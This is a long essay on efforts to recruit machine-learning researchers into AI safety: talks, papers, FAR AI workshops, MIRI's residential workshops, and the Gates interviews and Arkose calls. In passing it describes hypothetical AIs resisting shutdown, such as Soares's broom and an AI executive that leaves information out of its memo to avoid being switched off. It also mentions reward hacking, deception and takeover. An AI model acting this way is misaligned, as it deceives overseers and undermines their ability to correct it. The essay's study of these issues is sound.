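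Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, presented AI safety to Google staff as a programming problem. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a transcript of the talk published that spring, he rejected the Terminator as a picture of the danger and instead used Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom scores 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 when it isn't, its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. Even when the broom calculates that probability as 99.9 per cent, it can raise its expected score slightly by fetching more water in case of a leak, so it never stops.

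Because of instrumental convergence, the broom would also try to stop anyone from switching it off. Soares considered adjusting the scores so that the broom expects the same result whether or not anyone presses an off button. The broom would then leave the button alone. But this is equivalent to telling the broom that nobody will ever press the button, so it would accept an update that deleted the button as dead code. Soares said nobody had yet found a design that met all his conditions.

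He assumed his listeners could follow an argument about code, and that most programmers already understood that a system's ability does not determine its goal. But he also asked them to accept that advanced systems would compete with people for resources, that the systems' abilities would probably grow quickly, and that aligning them would be hard. He told them the future of civilisation might depend on writing code that worked the first time.

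The work described in Bostrom's publicity and Soares's talk made sense only to people who accepted a belief about future machines, whereas *Concrete Problems* required only agreement that machine-learning systems sometimes fail. Yet Soares's broom and the vase-breaking robot pose much the same problem, and Soares ended by recommending the paper as a good place to start. Amodei and colleagues expected the same basic difficulties to grow more important as AI improved, but Soares thought engineers could make today's systems reliable and still be unprepared for more capable ones. He compared advanced AI to a rocket, which explodes more often than an aeroplane crashes because it endures far greater stress, though both depend on the same physics.

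### A longer agenda, and a place at the main conference

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) offered a broader programme in the same style. Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI had worked on both papers, and Nicholas Carlini was at Google. The 2021 paper covered four areas: robustness to attacks and rare events; monitoring, which includes finding hidden functions in a model; alignment; and "systemic safety", such as using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. It explained why each problem matters and suggested research that someone could begin within a few years.

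Hendrycks and colleagues were more direct about the future than the 2016 paper had been. They defined the field as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", where a long-tail risk is rare but extreme. Their examples still came from ordinary engineering. A self-driving car should not treat a stop sign held upside down by a traffic officer as an instruction to stop. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. Even their case for starting early relied on a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that designers make about three-quarters of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development.

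Three of the four authors then took the agenda to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues invited researchers to a 2022 session on the same four areas. Academics build careers on papers and conference talks, so a session at NeurIPS let them work on safety within their profession.

### The Alignment Workshops

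FAR AI's Alignment Workshops bring together invited researchers from companies and universities, often just before a conference that many of them already plan to attend. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) describes the workshops as field-building, intended to teach machine-learning researchers about current safety work and help them find collaborators. Researchers from AI companies and universities organised the first one, according to *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*. The attendance figures below come from the organisers.

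| Place | Date | Attendance | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 | Main talks and short "lightning" talks |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | Keynote, 12 talks, 25 lightning talks |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | One day of talks, then an informal meeting |
| Santa Cruz, California | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | Talks, with open discussions each evening |
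| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | More than 40 presentations in a day |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | Talks and panels |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | More than 200 | Keynotes, talks, lightning talks |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | No figure given | One day, off the record by default |

These figures add up to nearly 1,170 attendances by a smaller number of people, since some came more than once. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, spoke at all of the last five workshops in the table.

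Frontier AI companies have taken part in the workshops throughout. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the employers of participants in New Orleans. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) lists Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, on the programme committee. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports a keynote by Jan Leike, who had also spoken at the first workshop. Open Philanthropy recommended $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 a participant, which gives a rough idea of what this kind of outreach costs. The workshop may also have had other funding.

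The workshops combine the technical approach with open discussion of catastrophe. In San Francisco, Christiano spoke about how misalignment could lead to an AI takeover. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) quotes Bengio's fear, expressed in his keynote, that his children and grandchild "might not have a life in 10, 20 years". A day of talks on subjects such as reward hacking and software vulnerabilities followed. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a panel of leading funders of alignment research, where researchers who wanted to change topic could hear from people who might fund their work. The rules in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* resemble those in Puerto Rico in 2015. Nobody may report a conversation without clear consent, though speakers can choose to go on the record.

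Some guests are already committed to the field. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, kyungeunlim describes going to London as a newcomer, but one who came from a competitive AI safety fellowship. The organisers invited only about 15 per cent of the fellows who applied. Guests could book private meetings through an app, and kyungeunlim had three or four a day. Such meetings are a good way to find a collaborator or a job, but organisers learn little from them about whether they can interest a sceptical engineer.

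FAR AI describes the workshop talks at length and mentions positive feedback, but its accounts do not include how many guests later changed research topic, started a collaboration or moved to a safety job. Attendance grew from 80 people to more than 300, which shows that researchers want to come. However, public interest in AI rose sharply over the same years, and a larger field would increase attendance even if earlier workshops had recruited no one.

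### Do recruits reach the harder problems?

A researcher who joins because a problem is interesting may keep to work that is interesting, easy to measure and useful to an employer. Critics worry that such recruits will improve products and do little to reduce the risk of extinction. Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, raised a similar concern with Amodei on Conn's podcast. Amodei hoped that good results would attract people until the field had enough of them. Baum replied that, in his experience, researchers often crowd into popular areas instead of going where the need is greatest.

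If a company would have paid anyway for work like that on the speech recogniser, persuading an engineer to call it safety adds little. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that developers have incentives to make systems partly robust but rarely prepare them for extreme events outside past experience. Recruits who work on those events probably add more than recruits who reduce everyday errors, but they may find it harder to publish or to interest a manager.

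Survey evidence gives the critics some indirect support. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* covers about 125 alignment researchers in May 2024, and the longer account, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that they generally did not think the field was poised to solve alignment. But they could believe that because the field is too small or because companies are moving too fast. The result also does not separate out researchers who entered the field through technical problems, so it cannot show that this route leads them to the wrong work.

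Defenders of the technical approach answer that recruits learn the field first and may take up harder questions later. The problems chosen in 2016 remain relevant. In San Diego in 2025, FAR AI's Adam Gleave listed reward hacking and deception among the faults of the latest systems, so an engineer who had started with the cleaning robot would have relevant experience. This supports Amodei's expectation that the problems would persist, but it does not settle Soares's objection, which is about systems more capable than any that people can test today.

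The 2016 authors were already worried about AI when they wrote the paper, and four of them were advising Open Philanthropy. Their later careers are therefore weak evidence for the defenders, even though Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic and Christiano to speak about takeover. Bengio is a better example of someone who changed his mind. According to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, he was sceptical until the release of ChatGPT and the rapid advances that followed, so a technical agenda did not persuade him.

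Other critics think the technical framing leaves out too much of the present. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with real cases and examines what the framework fails to cover. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI also want more practical work. In *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argues that theorists who want engineers to use their ideas should make testable predictions and account for computing costs. If he is right, people who start with practical problems may be better placed to solve the harder ones, provided they move on to them.

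In small studies since then, researchers have rated technical and philosophical readings, but their ratings do not show what they later worked on. FAR AI could learn more by asking both its guests and the applicants it turned away, a year later, what they are working on. The comparison would be imperfect, because organisers presumably invite the people they think most promising, but it would be better evidence about recruitment than another attendance figure.

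## Residential workshops for engineers: AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI, which Thiel and Tallinn had funded in its early years, ran a series of residential workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) between February 2018 and early 2020. Its partner was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Programmers spent four days in a house at Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Guests at FAR AI's Alignment Workshops hear a day or two of talks and then go back to work, but MIRI hoped that some of its guests would not return to their jobs, and it hired some of them.

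### Who came, and why MIRI wanted them

MIRI's work had been mostly mathematical, but by 2018 it also needed people to build software. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) gives a target of hiring ten new research staff by the end of 2019, and says the new projects required skills that were easier to hire for. Much of the code was in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, so the organisers looked for guests who used it and similar languages.

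MIRI (2018) described the early workshops as invite-only events for "potential future hires who have strong engineering backgrounds". The organisers later took applications online. They also admitted mathematicians and physicists, according to CFAR (2019). CFAR's *May Newsletter* told computer scientists that they needed no previous experience of AI risk.

The format had two forerunners. Since 2015 MIRI and CFAR had run a summer programme of about two weeks for people with a serious interest in alignment. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* calls it an "extended retreat". In 2018 more than 170 people applied for its 30 places. In September 2016 CFAR also held a single workshop for machine-learning researchers, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The workshop covered most of CFAR's usual course and added a day on alignment. AIRCS was smaller, with about 15 guests instead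 of 23, and spent more time on AI.

### Four days in Bodega Bay

Guests paid nothing, and MIRI covered the direct costs. According to *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, MIRI's page advertising the workshops, MIRI would fly people in from anywhere in the world and travel with them on the two-hour drive from its Berkeley office. They stayed in a former bed-and-breakfast, where most shared sleeping quarters. MIRI also lent researchers to teach, and CFAR contributed about a third of its staff time. Some of the money probably came from Open Philanthropy, which in February 2019 recommended $2,652,500 over two years for MIRI's general support and listed "computer scientist workshops" among the planned activities.

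About half the teaching was about reasoning in general. In one exercise, called double crux, two people who disagree look for a belief that their disagreement depends on, so that either would change their mind if they were wrong about it. Guests practised such techniques on a problem of their own, about either AI or their private lives. They also sat in "circles", guided conversations in which people try to notice and describe what they are feeling.

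The other half covered AI, including forecasts, rival accounts of the main technical problems, and possible paths for research. In one talk, Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also did much of its recruiting, compared the computing power of machines with an estimate for brains. The comparison implied that a supercomputer should already have been able to simulate a person, and he asked the guests what was wrong with the argument.

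Classes took up only part of the time. Each lasted about 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks, and staff kept rearranging the groups so that everyone met. In the evenings participants played games, went on night hikes or taught one another. At one workshop they wrote Haskell and heard a lecture on category theory and quantum circuits.

### How many guests took safety jobs

The organisers held eight workshops in 2018 and eight more in 2019. MIRI reported that one of the 2018 guests joined its staff full-time, four became interns and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. The full-time recruit was presumably Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had spent two years as an engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise.

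By August 2019 eight former guests had taken new full-time jobs in AI safety, and roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019). Four months later CFAR counted 12 who had taken technical safety jobs or internships, and believed the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of those cases. It also said that MIRI had hired six former guests. The share had risen from about half to three-quarters, but "non-trivial" is an easier test than "substantial", and the second judgement was CFAR's own rather than the guests'. Three of the 12 had already left those positions and were not working as alignment researchers.

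Neither organisation gave total attendance. At about 15 guests each, 16 workshops would have had about 240 places, so perhaps one place in twenty led to a safety job or internship. That is a good result for four-day workshops if they caused it. But staff had picked guests who seemed promising, and CFAR admitted that even in its clearest cases it could not confidently estimate what people would have done otherwise.

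MIRI added eight research staff in two years, close to its overall target, and MIRI (2019) said that it typically drew its hires from AIRCS. In November 2018 Shlegeris had predicted that MIRI would hire about ten engineers over the next year. It hired about five, and he came to think that it needed stronger programmers than he had first supposed. Some strong candidates also turned down work on AI risk for ordinary reasons. One had a comfortable, well-paid job and thought changing jobs was too much trouble.

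### Arthur Rainbow's application

Arthur Rainbow, a logician from France, attended a workshop in 2019 while applying for an internship, and later published a long account of it. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* links to the account, under the name Arthur Milchior, and to the discussion with staff that followed.

Rainbow had been a postdoctoral researcher who sometimes programmed. In February 2019 he saw a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in effective altruism to apply to MIRI. He applied, although he was not quite a software engineer or an effective altruist. He took an online programming quiz and had two hour-long interviews. MIRI then invited him to a workshop and set him a two-day programming task. He did well on the task, for which MIRI paid him more in two hours than a French doctoral student earned in a day.

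He hoped to learn at the workshop what he would do at MIRI and why its staff thought the danger was so great, but he left without a satisfactory answer to either question. One person told him that human-level AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away, and others pointed to the speed of progress, but he doubted that companies or universities would pay for the basic discoveries it might need. He never asked outright about the job, because by then reminding people that he wanted it seemed in bad taste. MIRI kept much of its research secret, so staff might not have been able to tell him much anyway.

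He was troubled most that the retreat was also a job interview. In the circles, he felt he had to be as honest as possible about his feelings while MIRI was deciding whether to hire him. When staff asked guests to work on a personal problem, his biggest one was that he needed a salary, and the person teaching him might later give an opinion on whether he should get one. On the last night, by the fire, he listened to Shlegeris and others talk about how hard it was to find interesting recruits. He had to fill in a feedback form before he knew the result of his application.

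A MIRI employee told Rainbow to think of the workshop as a place to socialise, not as an interview. On a trip to the beach, Rainbow raised the problem with Shlegeris, who agreed that circles could be difficult for an applicant but saw no way round it. Rainbow said things would be easier if he already had an answer about his application, then quickly added that he was not asking for one. He later called this dishonest. He was fairly sure MIRI would reject him and would have liked to know, but he thought asking might count against him.

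About half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI had discussed the application further and did not want to go ahead for now. Rainbow had to guess at the reasons. He had openly said he was not convinced the risk was so high, and a member of staff had told him his questions showed he did not really understand it.

Shlegeris replied in the comments on Rainbow's account. He praised Rainbow's ability but said he had guessed beforehand that Rainbow knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately. He said that inviting Rainbow had been a gamble and that the workshop had confirmed his guess. The workshop had therefore decided the matter, despite what the other employee had told Rainbow. Shlegeris thought he had warned Rainbow that it might be awkward, and wished he knew how to do it better. Rainbow did not recall a warning and said he would have liked to hear about the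 guess before he came.

Anna Salamon, who led the workshops for CFAR, added that they were only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI and that staff were gradually adjusting the format. She and Shlegeris disputed some of the remarks Rainbow had attributed to people, and Rainbow accepted that he had misremembered parts of an intense few days. He said he had not meant to complain and was glad to have gone. Another commenter thought the mixture of retreat and interview had affected Rainbow more than it affects most guests, but said he had encountered the same problem at many gatherings of effective altruists.

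### What several days together make possible

Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined MIRI in 2018, went to roughly eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to talk about AI safety. He did not want to give functional programmers who knew of him a wrong impression of MIRI because he had prepared badly, so he used the workshops to sharpen his arguments and find out which ways of talking worked with hardcore computer scientists. Unlike a speaker who visits a company once and hears a few questions, he could hear the same objection at several workshops and improve his answer. In his comment on Rainbow's account, he relied on his own impressions and did not say which approaches had worked. MIRI called him "a huge help with recruiting" because of his contacts.

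An employer can also learn more about how someone thinks from several days of conversation than from a two-hour interview or a coding test. CFAR hoped that knowing candidates better would improve MIRI's hiring choices. Candidates could get to know MIRI's staff too, and Rainbow greatly enjoyed Kmett's conversation about programming languages.

Salamon thought people needed time to absorb the subject. In her experience, taking superintelligence seriously was often more disorienting than losing a childhood religion. Some people no longer knew whether they were allowed to spend money on themselves, or how to enjoy a day at the beach with friends. People who only hear a talk have to deal with such worries alone. Many workshop guests came more than once, and spent the months in between at their ordinary jobs or studies, thinking over what they had heard.

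An outside reviewer of AI safety charities also praised the workshops in 2019 as a way for technically talented researchers to enter the field, and considered the lack of such routes one of the field's main bottlenecks. The praise was for this type of event, so it is weaker evidence that AIRCS itself changed many careers.

### Pressure on the guests

A guest in Bodega Bay could not leave as easily as someone at a talk, because they were staying in the hosts' house, two hours' drive from Berkeley, and might depend on the hosts for the journey home. The hosts' generosity could also make it harder to judge them. Before the workshop, Rainbow had read critics who thought MIRI resembled a cult, but he found it hard to be frightened of people who had just paid him the best wage he had ever earned. He may have been right not to worry, but the wage was not evidence for or against the critics' view.

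Salamon later criticised her own methods. In *Comment reply*, a 2022 post she describes as "personal guesswork", she discusses an exercise called internal double crux. A guest spent about 90 minutes in conversation with themselves about whether AI risk was real, setting their gut expectations against more abstract reasoning. Salamon had designed the exercise to help people think, but she gave it a prominent place in the workshops largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. She now suspects that it often helped people argue themselves out of sound doubts. One man who had burnt out doing safety work tried the exercise with her, stopped worrying, went back to the work and burnt out again a year or so later.

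She also tried to make the workshops impressive. Staff could not talk about MIRI's secret research, so she wanted guests to judge its chances of success by how well the staff appeared to think. This was a poor substitute for seeing the research, because a guest can admire someone's conversation without learning whether their research is any good.

Salamon's account is one person's hindsight, but she had no obvious reason to make her own work look worse than it was. Her account also makes the hiring figures harder to interpret. If she kept exercises because they won people over, some guests may have changed careers because the exercises were persuasive, not because they had weighed the argument well.

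Recruiting at a retreat adds to the problem by giving guests a reason to agree. When Shlegeris asked what was wrong with his comparison of brains and computers, Rainbow thought the whole comparison made no sense but gave a milder objection, partly because the stronger one was hard to explain and partly because it would probably not have helped his application. An employer learns most from a retreat when guests speak freely, but applicants who know the employer is watching have good reason to be careful.

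Organisers could reduce this conflict and keep the format by telling applicants in advance how likely an offer was, excusing them from exercises about feelings and private problems, and keeping the people who led those exercises out of the hiring decision. With these changes, MIRI would have learned somewhat less about its candidates. It could also have made every hiring decision before the workshop, but given what Shlegeris had guessed, Rainbow would then probably have got neither the internship nor the trip.

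Hosts also need clear rules on conduct when staff and guests live in the same house. CFAR said in 2019 that it had reformed its hiring, admissions and conduct policies after investigating its mistakes in dealing with one person, though it did not connect the case with AIRCS. Workshops were also hard on staff, who worked nearly all their waking hours. Five of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR gave burnout as a substantial reason.

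### Why the workshops stopped

MIRI had planned ten workshops for 2020, but the series ended early that year, before the Covid-19 pandemic closed such events. Salamon said in October 2021 that the pandemic was not the main reason they had not resumed. MIRI had discontinued the research programmes it had been hiring for, so it no longer needed the workshops to find recruits. In 2023 MIRI still had no plans to hold more. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025) announced the return of its general workshops, which it had last held in 2022.

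AIRCS depended on the plans of one employer, MIRI, which paid for the workshops and used them to fill its own vacancies. Programmes such as MATS, which prepare people for many employers, depend less on any one of them. MIRI's six hires are also weaker evidence of success because MIRI later ended the research programmes they had joined. The workshops' lasting value therefore depends largely on what the recruits did next, which the 2019 counts were made too early to show.

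## One-to-one conversations with researchers: the Gates interviews and Arkose

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, talked to 97 AI researchers over Zoom about where AI was heading and what might go wrong. Each conversation took 40 to 60 minutes, compared with four days for a MIRI workshop, and Gates wrote to strangers instead of choosing among applicants. The interviews were both research and outreach, since Gates made the case for AI risk to each person and then discussed their objections. Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered similar calls to machine-learning professionals until its funding ran out in 2025.

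### Who agreed to talk

Gates found 92 of the 97 researchers through papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference. The other five came by recommendation, and *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes them as generally more senior. *Interviews*, an archived web page about the project, calls the 92 "randomly selected", but only the invitations can have been random, because the response rate was usually below 5 per cent, according to a comment by Gates on LessWrong. Gates thought this favoured friendly people who had time to spare, and who liked talking about their work or wanted the fee. The email asked about AI's benefits and risks but did not mention AI safety, so it probably attracted few people already committed to the subject.

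Sixty-six of the interviewees worked in universities, 21 in companies, seven in both and three at research institutes. The largest group was the 38 doctoral students, and only three interviewees were full professors. At least 14 worked for companies with more than 50,000 staff. The results are therefore mostly about young academics, some of whom might later join a large technology company, and are weaker evidence about engineers who already work at one. University researchers accepted Gates's arguments slightly more often than company researchers did, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

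### The questions

The main questions came in roughly this order:

1. Which area of AI do you work in?
2. What excites you most about AI, and what worries you most?
3. What will the world look like in 50 years or more?
4. Will people ever build very general systems, perhaps able to do every current human job, and if so, when?
5. What do you think of the argument that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous?
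6. What do you think of the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and that this is dangerous?
7. Would you work on alignment research?

Gates introduced the fourth question by describing ten years of progress in deep learning, from 2012 to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and asking what would happen if money, talent and better hardware kept coming. For the fifth, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, and pointed out how hard it is to turn those instructions into a mathematical goal. In the sixth, Gates used the same AI to present the argument from instrumental convergence. The AI noticed that some of its plans failed because people shut it down. It needed human approval, and the humans wanted a one-page memo, so it left information out of the memo.

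Gates also asked some people about policy or their colleagues' attitudes. Most said whether they had heard of AI safety (76 per cent had) or AI alignment (41 per cent had). In later interviews, Gates asked whether the person had changed their mind about anything during the conversation.

### What the researchers objected to

Seventy-three of the 97 said at some point that people would eventually build such general systems, and 23 of those gave a date within 50 years. Thirty said at some point that it would never happen. Those who held to this view usually said they could not see it coming from current progress. Nine of the 30 also gave a date, and in the four cases that Gates checked, they did so after saying it would never happen.

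Fifty-five people accepted the alignment argument and 40 did not, while 55 accepted the argument about shutdown and 36 did not. These counts are biased towards agreement, because anyone who called an argument valid even once counted as accepting it, whatever else they said. At least 18 people gave answers on both sides of the alignment question. A colleague of Gates sorted most of the answers, and Gates did not check all of the sorting.

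*Interviews* lists the most common objections. Some researchers thought developers would solve alignment problems as part of their normal work. Others expected testing to catch faults before release, thought nobody would design the objective so badly, or said that alignment did not need to be perfect. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, so AI might be no more dangerous than people. Researchers who objected to the shutdown argument mostly said that developers would not give a system such incentives, or that people and other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen researchers said misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

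Most of these objections are predictions about how carefully developers will behave. An organiser might answer them with evidence about what companies test and what they miss, but will not answer them by explaining the logic of misalignment more clearly. Many interviewees also assumed that governments, AI companies or society had the problem under control. Gates and colleagues suggested telling these people how small the safety field was.

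### What changed afterwards

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Gates did not contact the other 11 again because they had already agreed to share their transcripts. Those 11 included all five recommended researchers.

| Outcome | Yes | People who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind about something during the interview | 24 | 58 | 41% |
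| Potentially interested in alignment research | 13 | 55 | 24% |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 | 82 | 51% |
| Reported a new action at work | 12 | 82 | 15% |

The first two shares are too high because of how Gates chose whom to ask. Gates tended not to ask about changed minds when someone seemed unmoved or frustrated, or about alignment research when someone had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive. Counting everyone without an answer as a "no" lowers the shares to 25 and 13 per cent of the 97. Gates also missed some people simply by introducing or stressing these questions late in the series, so the true figures probably lie in between.

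Almost everyone whom Gates emailed answered the follow-up, so this problem affects it much less. But Gates was asking people to judge what had caused their own beliefs and actions, after paying them for a friendly conversation. People could also report a "lasting effect" if the conversation had strengthened their doubts. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of the rest.

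A control group would have made these answers easier to interpret. Gates could have randomly assigned half of the willing researchers to discuss AI risk and the other half to discuss their own research, for the same time and fee. In July, Gates could have asked everyone the same neutral questions, such as whether they had started any work on safety since February. The control group's answers would have shown how much people change without a conversation about AI risk, whether through the news, their colleagues or a wish to please. If 15 per cent of one group had taken a new action and 5 per cent of the other, Gates would have needed about 140 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

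None of the 13 researchers who were potentially interested in alignment research later reported a new action at work. All 12 people who did report one had either said they were not interested or given no answer. This could easily be chance, because only 11 of the 13 answered the follow-up, and at the average rate one or two of them would have acted. Still, expressions of interest may be a poor measure for organisers to rely on. Saying they had changed their minds was a better sign, with a rank correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect. Politeness may explain part of that correlation, since people who wanted to please the interviewer in March may still have wanted to in July.

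### What would interest them

Almost all of the 13 said that to work on the problem they would need to learn more about it, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Researchers also wanted to know where alignment overlapped with their work and skills. People who declined often felt the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other priorities, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first, and others felt too far from the forefront of the field to contribute much.

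Accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to whether people were interested in alignment research. Among those who answered both questions, 12 of the 37 who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 4 of the 13 who did not. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates suspects that many people took the question about interest to be a practical one about whether they were free to fit such a project into their current research. This supports the approach of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". An organiser who wants a researcher's time should probably offer a project close to that person's current work.

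In the same analysis, Gates looked for traits that could help an organiser decide whom to approach. Believing that general AI would arrive was almost a precondition for worrying about it. Researchers at higher-ranked universities and those with a higher h-index, a measure of how often others cite someone's papers, were more sympathetic to the arguments. Specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, tended to be sympathetic, and specialists in computer vision less so. But Gates did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so some of the patterns are likely to be false, and Gates distrusted most of the results on subfields. Neither sympathy for the arguments nor beliefs about when general AI would arrive predicted whether an interview would have an effect months later.

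### Marius Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, reached similar conclusions from looser evidence. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on conversations with between 100 and 200 people, most of them doctoral students, over several years. Some conversations were long, and others were brief chats beside a poster. Hobbhahn gives his impressions instead of counting responses.

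People were less likely to take Hobbhahn seriously when he began with human extinction, and more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a neural network. Most worried more about people misusing AI than about accidents, an objection that Gates also heard. Hobbhahn recommends sending academics papers instead of blog posts, which they tended not to take seriously. He also recommends suggesting a topic near their own, such as designing better rewards for someone who works on reinforcement learning.

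Hobbhahn also noticed that people who wanted to contribute were often more interested in making their existing topic sound like safety than in changing it substantially. He admits that he had done this himself, and he thought it understandable because doctoral students need publications and safety research could be hard to publish. But the pattern, which Gates's yes-or-no questions could not pick up, gives some support to critics who fear that a technical approach attracts people without redirecting their work.

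Even people who agreed that the problem was very serious and knew they could help rarely changed what they did. Hobbhahn therefore stopped trying to convert anyone. He explained why some people worked on AI safety, described a few ways into the field and let his listeners decide. He found that this made him more open to criticism, and thought a hard sell could feel like a visit from a Jehovah's Witness. He knew of people who had entered the field after talking to him, but does not say how many. He also thought that simply persuading academics that the subject was reasonable was worthwhile, since they review papers, teach students and help decide who gets funding.

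Sources disagree about whether senior researchers are more sympathetic to concerns about AI risk. Hobbhahn found postdoctoral researchers and professors the most dismissive, but he spoke to only a handful of professors. Gates found little difference by age and more sympathy among highly cited researchers. Ash Jafari's *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found more sympathy among researchers with five years' experience or less. The relationship between speaker and listener may explain some of the difference. Hobbhahn was a student talking to people with more power and experience, whereas Gates had a Stanford position and thought that friendliness and status had helped. Gates also expected established researchers to need a longer exchange, because they would have to fit a new idea into more developed views.

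### What has probably aged

All of these conversations took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts are probably the most outdated part. Researchers who could not see how the progress of early 2022 would lead to general AI have since had nearly five more years of progress to consider. The request for examples in current systems is also easier to meet, now that models have broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Those incidents also weaken the objection that testing will catch faults in time.

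Working on alignment is probably also less risky for a researcher's reputation now. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compares academics' earlier suspicion to how people react to someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The same article reports that safety research has since gained acceptance. In a later comment, Hobbhahn also found people much more receptive, though by then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society.

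The practical findings have probably lasted better. Researchers still have to publish and find funding, and a new model does not give them the skills to work on a different subject. Arkose, which made all its calls after ChatGPT's release, still spent much of its time on these problems.

### From the Field Building Hub to Arkose

In July 2022 Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub, funded by the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Over about six months the Hub analysed the interviews, brought the number of public transcripts to 83 and built a website that answered common objections. It also paid for a small test of which safety readings researchers found persuasive.

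According to Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), the Hub was meant to take on projects that other people suggested and to mentor newcomers, but it did very little of either. Gates had also considered helping with outreach inside OpenAI and DeepMind, but concluded after talking to people that this mostly needed insiders. Gates did not fully assess the Hub's impact, and blamed laziness and not knowing how to do so.

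Arkose, the narrower successor, received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in mid-2023 and began its calls that December. Gates's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* invited professors, doctoral students and company researchers and engineers who were fairly new to the subject. On a call, Arkose explained the risk of catastrophe, discussed safety research related to the person's field and went through jobs, grants and training. Afterwards it could introduce the person to one of about 40 experts, and it checked on the progress of people who set themselves goals. Arkose often discussed open grants, especially with professors, and stressed to many people that safety was a serious field with papers at top conferences.

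Victoria Brook took over from Gates in mid-2024. By June 2025 Arkose had spoken to 311 people, for an average of 37 minutes, and 96 per cent of them had only one call. It found 179 of them by emailing people who had papers at three leading conferences. It wrote to between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3 per cent responded.

The response rate fell from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent after Brook took over. Arkose said in a funding appeal that this was probably because it had written to the most promising people first and because Brook's British working hours suited Americans badly. A second caller in the United States could have fixed the hours, but the supply of suitable researchers was limited. Arkose judged that 46 per cent of the people it spoke to after emailing them had no previous knowledge of AI safety, even though most of the calls took place more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

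Arkose's main measure of success was whether people said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Seventy-eight per cent of those who gave feedback said it had, but only 52 per cent gave any, so about 40 per cent of everyone Arkose called reported an acceleration. Most reported gains were modest. Of the 86 responses Arkose had by mid-2024, 62 per cent reported an acceleration of up to three months, 14 per cent reported three to twelve months, and three people reported a significant change of direction. People gave these estimates straight after the call, before they had acted on it.

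Arkose also sent a form six months after each call. After 223 calls, many of them too recent to follow up, it had received 12 replies. Five of those people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. But people who had acted on the call were probably more willing to reply. Arkose later published a chart of further answers but was reluctant to describe individual successes, citing privacy.

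Arkose estimated that a future year with 300 calls would cost $25,000 a month, or about $1,000 a call. Open Philanthropy's grant came to a similar amount for each participant at FAR AI's New Orleans workshop. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Arkose $693,000 in total, or about $2,200 for each of the 311 calls, although the money also paid for setting up the organisation and running its website.

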